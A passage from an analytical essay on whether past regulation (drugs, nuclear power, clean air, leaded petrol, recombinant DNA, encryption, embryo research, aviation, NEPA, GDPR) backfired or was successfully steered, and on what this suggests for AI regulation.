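Peltzman compared the 1962 law with the 1938 law, which already required a safety review, and the later studies compare slower review with faster review. None of them compares the FDA with an unregulated market. They support the view that the 1962 law was expensive and that parts of it were badly designed, but they don't show that patients would be better off if companies could sell drugs without regulation.

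### Nuclear power

People who fear overregulation of AI often point to American nuclear power. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, created in 1975, kept tightening its rules until new plants became uneconomical. The post treats this as reassuring, since the rest of the economy carried on. But it doesn't measure how much of the increase in costs came from the rules.

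In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (2020), Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues tried to break down the increase in nuclear construction costs. More than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs outside the reactor hardware, such as supervising workers. The cost of the containment building, which is meant to hold in radiation after an accident, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explain only part of that increase. At recent plants, labour productivity was as little as a thirteenth of what the industry had expected.

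Regulation's share of the costs is hard to calculate from these findings. If an inspector orders a change to half-built pipework, the cost is recorded as engineering hours and idle labor. Regulation therefore causes some soft costs, while others come from poor management or from starting to build before the design is finished.

International comparisons help a little. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus, 2016) gives costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, more than half of all ever built. American costs rose steeply, even for reactors finished before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. French costs rose much less. In South Korea, which built the same designs repeatedly, the cost per unit of capacity fell by about half between the early 1970s and 2008. If these figures are right, a country can regulate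 nuclear safety without making every plant more expensive than the last.

Jonathan Koomey, Nathan Hultman and Arnulf Grubler disputed this in a 2017 reply, objecting that the study used overnight costs, which leave out interest during construction. This makes slow projects look cheaper than they were, and delay is one of the main ways regulation could raise costs. They also doubted the Korean figures, which came from the industry and had no independent audit. So it is unproven that safety rules alone killed American nuclear power, but rules that changed during construction quite likely did a lot of damage.

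Utilities that didn't build or run nuclear plants mostly burned fossil fuels instead. In *Impacts of nuclear plant shutdown on coal-fired power generation and infant health in the Tennessee Valley in the 1980s* (2017), Edson Severnini studied two large plants that closed in 1985, when regulators were scrutinising the industry more closely after Three Mile Island. Coal plants replaced most of their electricity. In the places where pollution increased most, average birth weight fell by about 134 grams. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in a 2019 working paper that Germany's decision to close its reactors was costing $12 billion a year, more than 70% of it from deaths due to air pollution.

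A large nuclear reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson, in *Electricity generation and health* (2007), estimated that air pollution from European coal plants killed about 25 people per terawatt-hour. By that estimate, replacing one reactor with coal would kill about 200 people a year, although the number would be much lower for gas or cleaner coal plants. Estimating the deaths caused by nuclear safety rules would require multiplying this figure by the number of reactors the rules prevented, which nobody knows.

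Whether these rules backfired depends on the outcome they were meant to improve. Nobody is known to have died from radiation after an accident at an American commercial reactor, so the regulators may have done well at the job Congress gave them, which didn't include counting deaths from coal. An AI regulator with a similarly narrow task could prevent accidents involving one kind of system while pushing customers toward a more dangerous substitute.

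### Clean air and lead

The Clean Air Act of 1970 gives supporters of regulation a strong case. Congress later ordered the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to evaluate the law, and the agency published *The Benefits and Costs of the Clean Air Act, 1970 to 1990* in 1997. The EPA compared actual outcomes with a simulation in which pollution controls stayed as they were in 1970. It estimated that cleaner air prevented about 205,000 early deaths in 1990 alone. Over the two decades, it put the benefits at $22.2 trillion, with a range from $5.6 trillion to $49.4 trillion, and compliance costs at about $0.5 trillion.

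The EPA was evaluating its own rules, so it had an interest in finding large benefits, even though a panel of outside scientists checked the work. The simulated history also favors the law because it assumes that states, cities and companies would have added no controls of their own for twenty years. In *Clearing the Air* (1999), Indur Goklany argued that some kinds of air pollution had been falling before 1970. About three-quarters of the estimated benefits come from avoiding deaths caused by airborne particles, so the total relies heavily on a few epidemiological studies and on the EPA's value of $4.8 million per death avoided.

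If the true benefits were a tenth of the EPA's central estimate, they would still be more than four times the costs. The agency's bias could easily have turned a true ratio of 10 to 1 into an estimate of 40 to 1, but it is much harder to believe that the law as a whole did more harm than good. The analysts evaluated the law as a package, so the large total could still include provisions that weren't worth their cost.

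Independent economists have tested part of the result by comparing counties whose pollution exceeded a federal limit with counties below it, where the law imposed looser controls. In *Air Quality, Infant Mortality, and the Clean Air Act of 1970* (2003), Kenneth Chay and Michael Greenstone estimated that the stricter controls saved about 1,300 infants in 1972. With Carlos Dobkin, they made a similar comparison for adults and found that pollution fell but adult deaths did not clearly fall with it. This finding bears on the EPA's estimate because most of the benefits it counts come from preventing adult deaths. It doesn't refute the estimate, since the study covered only a few years and an adult's health reflects decades of exposure.

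The removal of lead from petrol is an even clearer success. Refiners added lead to stop engines knocking. The EPA began to restrict it in the 1970s, partly because it ruined the catalytic converters that carmakers needed to meet new exhaust limits. In *Chronological Trend in Blood Lead Levels between 1976 and 1980*, Joseph Annest and colleagues (1983) found that Americans' average blood lead level fell by 37% in four years, closely following the amount of lead in petrol. By about 1990 the average blood level was nearly 80% lower than in the late 1970s. Food companies had also stopped using lead solder in cans, so petrol doesn't explain the entire decline, but the close match over time indicates that it was the main cause.

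The Reagan administration came to office looking for regulations to relax, and considered loosening the limits on lead in petrol. After health experts objected, the EPA tightened them in 1982. In 1985, after a detailed analysis by its own staff, it cut the limit for leaded petrol from 1.1 grams per gallon to 0.1. Refiners that removed lead early could sell credits to slower ones, which made the change cheaper.

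### Predicted and actual costs

The results of a single law are weak evidence about regulation in general. Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson (2000), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, collected 28 rules for which someone had compared the predicted cost with the actual one. The predicted total was too high for 14 rules and too low for only 3. Whether this counts in favor of regulation depends on why the predictions were wrong.

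Harrington and colleagues found that, for rules from the EPA and the workplace-safety agency, predictions of the cost per unit were too low about as often as they were too high. Total costs were often lower than predicted, partly because the rules had achieved less than expected, so the agencies had probably overestimated the benefits too. In a hypothetical case, an agency expects 1,000 factories to install a filter at $1 million each. If only 600 do, the air is dirtier than the agency promised and the total cost is $600 million instead of $1 billion, even though the agency got the price of a filter right.

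By contrast, rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable permits, consistently had lower unit costs than predicted. Companies' unexpected innovations seem to have been an important reason. Harrington later examined a larger set of rules in *Grading Estimates of the Benefits and Costs of Federal Regulation* (2006) and found no clear tendency for agencies to exaggerate the ratio of benefits to costs, although their estimates for individual rules were often far off.

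The most widely cited totals come from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, which put the annual benefits of major federal rules over the decade to September 2016 at $219 billion to $695 billion and the annual costs at $59 billion to $88 billion. The office added up the agencies' own estimates, most of which were forecasts made before the rules took effect. The totals leave out the many rules whose benefits or costs no agency had expressed in money. Most of the benefits come from the EPA's air rules, largely through fewer deaths from fine particles. The totals therefore rely on much the same epidemiology as the Clean Air Act study, so they aren't independent evidence for its findings.

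Forecasts can still show how much rules differ. In *Reviving Regulatory Reform* (2000), Robert Hahn used the agencies' own figures and found that federal rules had large net benefits as a group, but that more than 40% of the individual rules would have failed a cost-benefit test. The true share may be higher, because agencies have little reason to make their own rules look bad.

Governments rarely check whether their rules worked. When President Obama ordered agencies to review their existing rules in 2011, most looked for paperwork to cut. In *Learning from Experience* (2014), a study for a federal advisory body, Joseph Aldy found that few of these reviews measured what the rules had achieved. He recommended that agencies plan the evaluation when they write the rule, so that they collect the data they will need.

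### Famous cases are not a sample

Thalidomide, nuclear power and leaded petrol are famous because their results were extreme, and such cases can distort people's view of regulation. In a hypothetical set of 100 rules, again with invented values, 60 do slight good, worth 1 point each, and 30 do slight harm, worth −1 each. Six are great successes worth 20 points each, and four are disasters worth −20 each. Together they are worth 70 points, so regulation does good on average. Someone who remembers only the four disasters will think that it almost always fails, while someone who remembers only the six successes will want as much of it as possible. If legislators could drop the 34 harmful rules, the total would rise from 70 to 180, so steering can bring large gains even when the average is positive.

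AI Impacts' post lists technologies that societies held back, including nuclear power, geoengineering and human cloning. This is a sensible way to show that restraint is possible, which is the post's aim, and the post says that most technologies have never faced such limits. But the list can't be used to estimate how often regulation stifles a field, because it was selected to include only fields where something was stifled.

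Researchers also select cases they can measure. Economists often study air pollution because hundreds of counties have monitors, whose readings can be compared with death certificates. Being able to measure pollution may also help regulators do well, so the academic literature could make a reader too optimistic about regulation in general.

Some effects of regulation can't be observed. Seidman recounts that at Senate hearings in 1973, Gaylord Nelson challenged Peltzman to name one significant drug that Britain had and America lacked. Peltzman replied that he was not a pharmacologist, and that his estimate included drugs that companies had never developed because of the law. Nelson told him that he had no case, but nobody can name a drug that was never invented. Defenders of safety rules have the same problem, since they can't identify the child whom a drug trial saved or the reactor that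 would have melted down without those rules.

A proper test of the commenter's claim would require a random sample of rules and a fair comparison for each, and no such study exists. The available evidence suggests that major American regulation has done more good than harm in total, largely through cleaner air, but that a substantial minority of individual rules have done more harm than good. The claim that regulation is "counterproductive in most other fields" is stronger than this evidence supports. Still, a prediction about a new AI law based on the average past rule would need a very wide margin of error in both directions.

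### What the successes had in common

Lead, and to a lesser extent air pollution in general, had features that were missing in the fields where regulation has gone less well. The table shows a rough judgement of each case.

| Subject of the rules | Could officials measure the harm? | Did companies know a remedy? | How soon did results show? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead in petrol | Yes, in blood | Yes, other ways to stop knocking | Within a few years |
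| Airborne particles | Yes, though the number of deaths is disputed | Mostly, such as filters and cleaner fuel | Years for infants, decades for adults |
| New drugs | Partly, through trials | Yes for testing, less so for rare side effects | Quickly for some harms, very slowly for lost benefits |
| Nuclear accidents | Hardly, because they are so rare | Partly | Almost never |

Even a measurable harm gets little attention if nobody is required to review it. Asimov Press' *Why the FDA Is Slow to Remove Drugs* describes the case of phenylephrine, a decongestant. In the early 1970s, a panel reviewed 14 studies of the oral form, most of them paid for by its manufacturer, and judged the drug effective even though only a few showed any benefit. It stayed on sale for about fifty years before the FDA acted against it in 2024. A simple trial could have shown at any time whether the drug worked, but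 the approval had no expiry date and the makers had no reason to run one.

These comparisons don't prove that measurement caused the good results. Regulators may have had an easier job where the harm was obvious and the remedy was cheap. This uncertainty hardly affects predictions of how well AI rules will work, because under either explanation rules do better when officials can see the harm and companies know how to reduce it.

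Some AI rules could have these advantages. An agency can count crashes by self-driving cars and investigate each one, as aviation authorities do with aircraft. It can also test how often a chatbot gives wrong advice about a medicine, and a developer whose chatbot does badly can try to fix it and repeat the test. Like air pollution rules, rules against these harms may have uneven but often worthwhile results.

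Catastrophic risk from advanced AI is more like the nuclear case. There is no record of past catastrophes to show whether a precaution lowers the risk, so regulators could add requirements for years without learning which ones help. The substitutes may change faster than the rules. The remedy is also less certain than it was for nuclear engineers, who understood how a reactor could overheat. The EPA could order refiners to take nearly all the lead out of petrol because they already knew how to make petrol without it. AI developers don't yet have a comparably reliable way to give a very capable system the goals they intend.

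## Historical cases in which rules were redirected

In the 1970s, FDA managers sped up the approval of heart drugs without a change in the law. The 2023 commenter doubted that outsiders could do anything similar. The five cases below test that doubt. Each account covers what rule was expected without intervention, who intervened and how, what changed in the text or its application, whether the amount of regulation also rose, and whether the change lasted.

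### Genetic engineering

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut DNA from different organisms and join the pieces. They often put this *recombinant DNA* into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and some feared that an altered strain could escape and spread cancer or resistance to antibiotics. No government was planning to regulate the work. In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford University and several colleagues published a letter asking scientists to suspend two kinds of experiment. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, one would give bacteria a type of resistance they lacked, and the other would attach genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria copy and exchange.

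About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide what should replace the pause. They agreed that research could continue with precautions that matched the danger. They also ruled out a few experiments, including the cloning of DNA from highly dangerous pathogens (*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025). The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued guidelines based on this plan in June 1976. They set four levels of laboratory containment, from P1, for organisms considered harmless, to P4, which required airlocks and protective clothing. Scientists who ignored the guidelines risked losing their grants but broke no law. Private companies didn't have to follow them, although the Congressional Research Service (1982) reported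 that most did.

By then, according to *Germ Line Gene Editing*, Senator Edward Kennedy had complained that the scientists at Asilomar were making public policy in private. On the evening the NIH announced its guidelines, Mayor Alfred Vellucci of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on research at Harvard and MIT. The universities paused their P3 work while a board of citizens studied the dangers, with a complete ban threatened if the board failed to agree on acceptable rules. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes public meetings twice a week throughout the autumn. In February 1977 the city council passed an ordinance that let the work resume, with a biohazards committee and regular inspections. Time's *Doomsday* called the new standards only slightly stricter than the NIH's. Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry,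 so the ordinance evidently didn't drive the field away, though two famous universities would probably have attracted companies under many different rules.

A federal law looked likely too. The Environmental Law Reporter (1977) found near-consensus that Congress would pass one, and members introduced twelve bills that year. The biologists now lobbied against a movement they had started. Berg and others had come to think their first fears were greatly exaggerated, and according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, 137 participants at a scientific conference signed a letter opposing Kennedy's bill. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reports that a congressman asked a Harvard lobbyist to write a new House bill. Congressional staff said the draft contained procedural errors, and another congressman replaced it.

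Congress passed nothing, but the lobbying may not have been the only reason. The House bill included strong *preemption*, meaning federal law would override state and local laws, while Kennedy wanted stricter local rules to survive. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* attributes the bills' failure to divisions within Congress. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, NIH director Donald Fredrickson gave more weight to the scientists' appeals. Not all the bills were severe. Zimmerman's *The Recombinant DNA Act* describes a House bill that would have extended the NIH's safety requirements to private laboratories for only two years.

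The guidelines needed correction, and Fredrickson thought this was clear within six months. The molecular biologists who wrote them had not consulted enough experts on infection, who knew how unlikely it was that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* would start an epidemic. But the NIH had included no procedure for revision, and the rules barely changed for two and a half years. Opponents also sued under an environmental law, in one case to stop an experiment designed to measure the risk. The revised guidelines of January 1979 exempted many experiments, relaxed the precautions for others and set out how to make further changes. The NIH loosened them again in the early 1980s. LeRoy Walters, who served three terms on its advisory committee, estimated in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the episode had delayed research by two or three years at most.

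The biologists did steer the rules, since they ended up with guidelines that officials could loosen instead of a statute that Congress would have had to amend. But they also introduced regulation where there had been none, and by 1977 they had nearly caused a law they didn't want. In the earlier formula, *dq* was large in 1974, when nobody yet knew whether *v* was positive. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites the lack of documented harm to public health since Asilomar as evidence that careful controls need not hold back science. But the safety record would look the same if the experiments had been harmless all along, which is roughly what the biologists came to believe.

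### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s it was almost entirely a government activity. Then academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate secretly without first sharing a key, and companies began to want encryption too. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, tried to slow its spread. According to *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, the NSA first tried and failed to stop government funding of the research. In 1979 it began talks with academics, who accepted that it had a legitimate interest in reviewing some of their work. This agreement broke down as commercial demand grew and companies felt shut out of the decisions.

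The US government classed encryption as a munition and restricted exports. By the early 1990s, the only encryption software companies could easily export had short keys, typically of 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion (2^40) possible values, and each additional bit doubles the work of guessing it. In 1995 a French student, using spare computers at his research institute, took eight days to find a 40-bit key used by the export version of the Netscape browser. The American version used 128-bit keys, which would have taken 2^88 times as long to guess.

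The Clinton administration proposed another approach in 1993, the Clipper chip. Telephones containing the chip would encrypt calls strongly, but two federal agencies would each keep half of a secret key for every chip. At the start of a call, the chip sent a block of data containing the key for that call, locked with the chip's own key. Police with a court order could get both halves, unlock the block and listen. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed how a user could prevent this police access. The receiving chip checked the block with a 16-bit code, which has only 65,536 possible values. A user could try random blocks and, in less than an hour on average, find one that passed the check but was useless to the police.

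Software companies and civil-liberties groups also opposed the chip. Few people bought it, and the government abandoned it. The export limits lasted longer. Congress had asked the National Research Council to study the subject, and its 1996 report, *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*, concluded that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages. Most members of its committee had received classified briefings, so officials couldn't easily dismiss them as uninformed. Court cases on free speech added pressure, and by 1999 more than half of the House had sponsored a bill to relax the controls. In January 2000 the government allowed companies to export most commercial encryption of any strength after a single review.

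This time the amount of regulation fell, and the export rules have stayed loose. The government kept seeking access by other means, including, according to Vermeer, attempts to put secret weaknesses into encryption standards. The old controls also did lasting damage. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using the weak keys once meant for export. The controls probably slowed the spread of strong encryption abroad, which was their purpose, so they didn't clearly backfire. But they made Americans' own communications less secure.

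Stigler would have expected the outcome, because an industry with a lot to gain helped remove a rule that was costing it money. The case is evidence that outsiders can defeat a harmful rule, but weaker evidence that they can get a government to write a good one.

### Embryo research in Britain

In July 1978 an English woman gave birth to the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation. Doctors could now keep human embryos alive in a laboratory, and no British statute dealt with experiments on them. In 1982 the government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock. Its 1984 report recommended that a new authority license fertility treatment and research, and that experimenting on an embryo more than 14 days after fertilisation should be a crime. Around day 14 a line of cells called the primitive streak appears, and soon afterwards the embryo can no longer split into twins.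 The committee thought the law needed a precise limit, though it didn't claim that biology proved 14 days to be the correct one. Three of its sixteen members opposed all research on embryos, and four others opposed creating embryos for research.

Britain was now heading for a ban on embryo research. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 in favour of the principle of a bill from Enoch Powell that would have outlawed it. Its opponents used up the debating time, and it failed. Medical bodies then set up a voluntary licensing authority that applied Warnock's 14-day limit, and scientists campaigned alongside families affected by inherited diseases. In April 1990, days before the decisive vote, Alan Handyside and colleagues reported pregnancies from embryos they had tested to avoid such diseases. The Commons voted 364 to 193 to allow research up to the 14-day limit, and the Human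 Fertilisation and Embryology Act became law that year.

The Act increased regulation, because the law had not previously required British scientists to have a licence, but it was much less restrictive than Powell's bill. This is a good example of a group improving a rule while making it more likely that some rule would be adopted.

The 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the lab has lasted for decades, partly because for most of that time it had almost no effect on researchers' work. Nobody could grow an embryo for close to 14 days until 2016, when two teams reached 12 or 13. In 2024 the British regulator proposed extending the limit to 28 days. People may find it easier to agree on a limit before anyone can cross it, a reason to act early that is missing from Collingridge's argument.

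### Reporting mistakes in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had nearly crashed the same way a few weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. Pilots who admitted errors to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) risked punishment. The FAA offered immunity in 1975, but many pilots didn't trust an agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, began collecting the reports instead.

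Under the Aviation Safety Reporting System, pilots and air traffic controllers describe incidents to NASA, whose analysts remove the names and look for hazards. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot reported the incident within ten days and broke the rule by accident. The immunity doesn't cover crimes or crashes, or pilots with another violation in the previous five years. The FAA narrowed the original immunity in 1979, but people kept reporting, and NASA has received more than two million reports.

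The FAA kept the rules for flying the same and changed only how it used its penalties. Nobody knows how many crashes the system has prevented. Because the reports are voluntary, a rise in their number could mean more danger or more trust. The World Economic Forum's *How can the aviation industry make AI safer?* (2022) recommends that AI developers share information about failures in a similar way. AI developers may have stronger reasons to keep quiet than pilots did, since a company that describes a flaw in its product may help competitors or people who want to sue it.

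The economic regulation of airlines needed a different remedy. From 1938 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge. Between 1950 and 1974, 79 companies applied to enter the main domestic market, and the board approved none of them. Economists had criticised this system for years before Senator Kennedy held hearings on it in 1975. The critics succeeded in 1978, when Congress passed a law that phased out the control of routes and fares but kept the FAA's safety rules protecting passengers.

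### Environmental review

Lynton Caldwell, a political scientist who advised the Senate, helped shape the National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 (NEPA). He argued that a declaration of environmental policy would achieve little unless it required agencies to act. The Act therefore requires federal agencies to write a detailed statement of the likely effects before any major action that would significantly affect the environment. Previously, they could build dams and highways with little study of the damage. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled, in a case about a nuclear plant at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland, that judges must enforce this requirement. Environmental groups could then delay projects by arguing in court that a statement was inadequate.

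Others could sue under NEPA too. The suits against recombinant DNA research relied on it, and Fredrickson called it a nightmare to apply a procedure familiar from dam-building to the hypothetical hazards of a laboratory. Michael Bennon and Devon Wilson (2023) studied large energy and transport projects that had completed a full environmental impact statement between 2010 and 2018. Opponents had sued over nearly two-thirds of the solar projects, a higher share than for pipelines. These projects aren't typical, because agencies handle the great majority of their decisions with much shorter reviews. But many environmentalists now want solar farms and power lines built quickly, and a law that earlier environmentalists won is one of the obstacles.

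*The negative feedback loop that could 'doom' AI* says that half a century after the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) passed, the country was "only nibbling" at its edges. Reform has since gone further. Congress set deadlines and page limits for environmental reviews in 2023, and in 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to give agencies more deference. Even so, advocates of a similar AI law should expect its mistakes to take a long time to fix.

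Opponents of AI regulation cite the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) to argue that advocates lose control of a law once they have won it. The reply is that one example does not establish a pattern, and critics would have to show that AI laws will resemble NEPA more than they resemble the Clean Air Act or the ban on chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. A likely reason for the different results is that NEPA requires a procedure but no particular environmental result, and gives opponents of almost any federal project grounds to sue. Opponents of a solar farm could not use a limit on lead in petrol to block it. If this is right, an AI law that let anyone challenge the adequacy of a company's impact assessment would be much easier to redirect than one that required a model to pass a specified test.

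### Where the comparisons with AI are weak

Vermeer compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and finds a weakness in each comparison. Inspectors can track uranium and detect nuclear tests, but the products of AI development are files that people can copy. The early internet posed no obvious danger to life. Encryption began in government and could probably do less harm than people fear from AI. Genetic engineers work with cell cultures and patients, which other laws already covered, and they broadly agreed on the main risks in the 1970s. AI researchers have no such agreement, and Vermeer notes that developers promptly ignored a 2023 call to pause training the largest models.

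He also treats the recombinant DNA of the 1970s as having no military use, although he warns that this has changed. His view was doubtful even for the 1970s, since the Soviet Union sent scientists to Asilomar while secretly starting a programme to use the new methods in biological weapons. The agreement among biologists didn't restrain governments that wanted to use the technique in secret, and one of the main worries about AI is that agreements would fail in the same way.

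The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Lessons from the Past for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2024) presents an essay by Susan Dudley on commercial flight, biotechnology and the internet. She asks whether AI's risks are so new that existing laws and agencies can't deal with them, and lists risks ranging from deepfakes to machines that surpass human intelligence. Her cases are much more useful for deepfakes than for such machines. Fraud laws still apply when someone uses a fake video, but no agency has supervised a technology that might be more intelligent than its regulators.

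### What the successes had in common

| Subject | Default | Who intervened | What they got | Amount of regulation | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic engineering | No rule in 1974, probably a statute by 1977 | Biologists and the NIH | Guidelines that officials could revise | Rose, then fell | Yes, in looser form |
| Encryption | Export limits and government access to keys | Companies, cryptographers and civil-liberties groups | Free export of most products | Fell | Yes, though disputes over access continue |
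| Embryo research | A ban | Warnock's committee, scientists and patients | Licensed research up to 14 days | Rose | Yes |
| Aviation errors | Punishment for pilots who admitted them | NASA and the FAA | Confidentiality and limited immunity | Fell slightly | Yes, with narrower immunity |
| Environmental review | Projects with little study of the damage | Environmentalists, senators and judges | Impact statements that courts enforce | Rose greatly | Yes, including the parts its supporters came to regret |

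In the first four cases, the people who intervened had a specific alternative to offer. Members of Parliament could vote for a 14-day limit instead of a ban, and pilots could send a report to NASA instead of the FAA. A respected body also stood between the government and the people it wanted to regulate. The NIH did this for the biologists, and the National Research Council did it in the encryption dispute. Ease of revision mattered less consistently. The DNA guidelines survived because they were easy to revise, but the 14-day limit lasted even though it was a rigid number in a statute.

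All four successes made it easier for people to do something, such as run an experiment, export software or admit a mistake. The people who benefited knew they would benefit and had good reasons to organise. NEPA is the only one of the five cases in which campaigners for a widely shared public benefit got new duties imposed on others, and it went the most wrong. That should worry people who want tighter rules against AI catastrophes. The health experts who defended the limits on lead in petrol are a counterexample, but they could point to measurements of lead in people's blood.

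### The limits of case studies

We can't know what would have happened if Congress had passed the two-year House bill. The law might have expired in 1979 with little harm done, or Congress might have renewed it for decades. Britain provides a partial comparison. Fredrickson notes that the Americans wrote a long code for recombinant DNA, while the British started with minimum rules and developed them case by case. Yet according to Walters, several industrial countries relaxed their policies at about the same time, so growing evidence of safety may have mattered more than the design of the American guidelines or the skill of their defenders.

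Researchers can also reach different conclusions by choosing different cases. Vermeer chose his four technologies mainly because influential people were already proposing them as models for AI. Lindsey (2026), in *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, studies the Industrial Revolution instead, and lists the American steamboat laws of 1838, 1852 and 1871 among efforts that failed to prevent harm. Conclusions can also depend on when a historian's account ends. The 1838 law did little to stop boilers exploding, so Congress passed a stronger one in 1852.

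A single case can support opposite lessons. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard urged his colleagues to stop publishing discoveries about nuclear fission, and some journals held papers back. According to Issues in Science and Technology, Soviet physicists noticed the missing papers, concluded that a bomb must be possible and pressed Moscow to act. A reader could conclude that scientists should keep fewer secrets or that they should have begun keeping them earlier, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that researchers still disagree about secrecy. Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, adds that governments adopted the nuclear controls they could agree on, not the most reliable ones. That a rule survived is therefore weak evidence that it was the best available.

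The most important limitation for estimating *dv* is that failed attempts at steering leave fewer traces than successful ones. Historians have written a great deal about Asilomar and the Warnock committee, but have had much less reason to write about the many groups whose sensible amendments legislatures ignored. The cases in this section therefore show that outsiders can sometimes improve a rule, but not how often they succeed.

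## Field studies and experiments on rules for data and algorithms

Rules about personal data and automated decisions are more like AI regulation than rules about drugs or nuclear reactors are. Researchers have measured the harms of these rules much better than the benefits, because app stores and investment databases record withdrawn apps and deals, but nobody keeps a similar record of privacy or fair treatment.

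### European privacy law and new apps

The European Union adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016, and it took effect in May 2018. An organisation that handles Europeans' personal data must have a legal ground for doing so, such as the person's consent. Fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide revenue.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the apps left the store, and in the quarters after GDPR took effect, developers introduced half as many new ones. The number of exits is hard to interpret because it counts abandoned apps the same as popular ones. The drop in new apps is more worrying. According to the summary in NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, new apps fell by 47%, and new apps that became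 successful fell by more than 40%.

Suppose developers used to launch 100 apps a quarter, of which 10 succeeded. After falls of that size, they would launch 53, of which fewer than 6 would succeed. If the law had kept out only worthless apps, there would still have been 10 successes. The 47 apps that were never launched would therefore have included more than 4 successes, a rate close to that of the rest, perhaps because developers can't tell beforehand which of their ideas will be popular. Peltzman reasoned similarly about the drugs that were never introduced after 1962.

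Janßen and colleagues then built a model of the app market and estimated that consumer surplus, the value users get from apps beyond what they pay for them, falls by about a third in the long run. They acknowledge that this estimate leaves out the value of any extra privacy.

The estimates also depend on attributing the changes of 2018 to the GDPR. Konrad Kollnig and Reuben Binns objected, in a reply published by the University of Oxford (2022), that the study had no control condition and lacked a key variable, so it probably overestimated the exits. A control is hard to find because the law covers any app offered to Europeans, wherever it was made. If Google removed many neglected apps in the same months, a study based on timing would count those removals as effects of the GDPR. Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German app developers and concluded that the law had made their work slower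 and more expensive, which gives some support to the paper's explanation.

### Investment and market concentration

Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, had a better comparison. They used the commercial databases Crunchbase and VentureXpert to compare European start-ups with American ones, and later also with those in the rest of the world. After May 2018, European start-ups made fewer deals and raised less money relative to the others. The fall was largest for companies that were newer, dealt in data or sold to consumers, roughly as one would expect if the GDPR was the cause.

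The size of the fall is less certain than its direction. A press release on PR Newswire reported 26.1% fewer deals a month and 33.8% less money per deal, which together would cut total investment by about half. AdExchanger, a trade publication, reported a 36% drop in investment, so the two sources can't be describing the same quantity. The press release quoted the head of research at the Data Catalyst Institute, who drew a lesson from the study about government restrictions on data, and Data Catalyst was one of Wagman's funders. That is a reason to want an independent replication, though it doesn't make the study wrong.

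Relative figures are also easy to misread. If European deals fell from 100 to 90 while American deals rose from 100 to 120, a study of this kind would report a 25% drop, although the number of European deals fell by only 10%. If an investor moved $10 million from Berlin to Boston, the gap between the two continents would widen by $20 million, even though total start-up funding stayed the same. The published version, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, found much smaller effects between the law's adoption and its entry into force. Either investors paid little attention to a law they had two years to study, or they reacted to something else that happened in 2018.

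Privacy rules can also favour large companies, since a small one spreads the cost of lawyers and record-keeping over fewer customers. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tested this on the outside suppliers that provide services such as advertising and visitor statistics to more than 27,000 leading websites. In the week after the GDPR took effect, websites' use of these suppliers for European visitors fell by 15%. Websites tended to keep the biggest suppliers, especially those owned by Google and Facebook, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. Both changes had disappeared overall by the end of 2018, but they lasted in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely.

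### What people got in return

In the week that websites dropped 15% of their suppliers, fewer companies presumably received data about Europeans. The drop is therefore evidence of a benefit as well as a harm, though most of the benefit faded within months.

In *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry* (2023), Guy Aridor, Yeon-Koo Che and Tobias Salz studied the records of a company that collected data from online travel agencies. They found that the company could observe 12.5% fewer consumers once it needed their consent. The people who refused gained some privacy, but the company could follow the remaining consumers for longer, and they became more valuable to advertisers. A likely explanation is that the people who refused used to protect their privacy by deleting cookies, the small files that identify a browser. Each deletion made the same person look like a new visitor,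 so the company's data on everybody else improved when these people were no longer in it.

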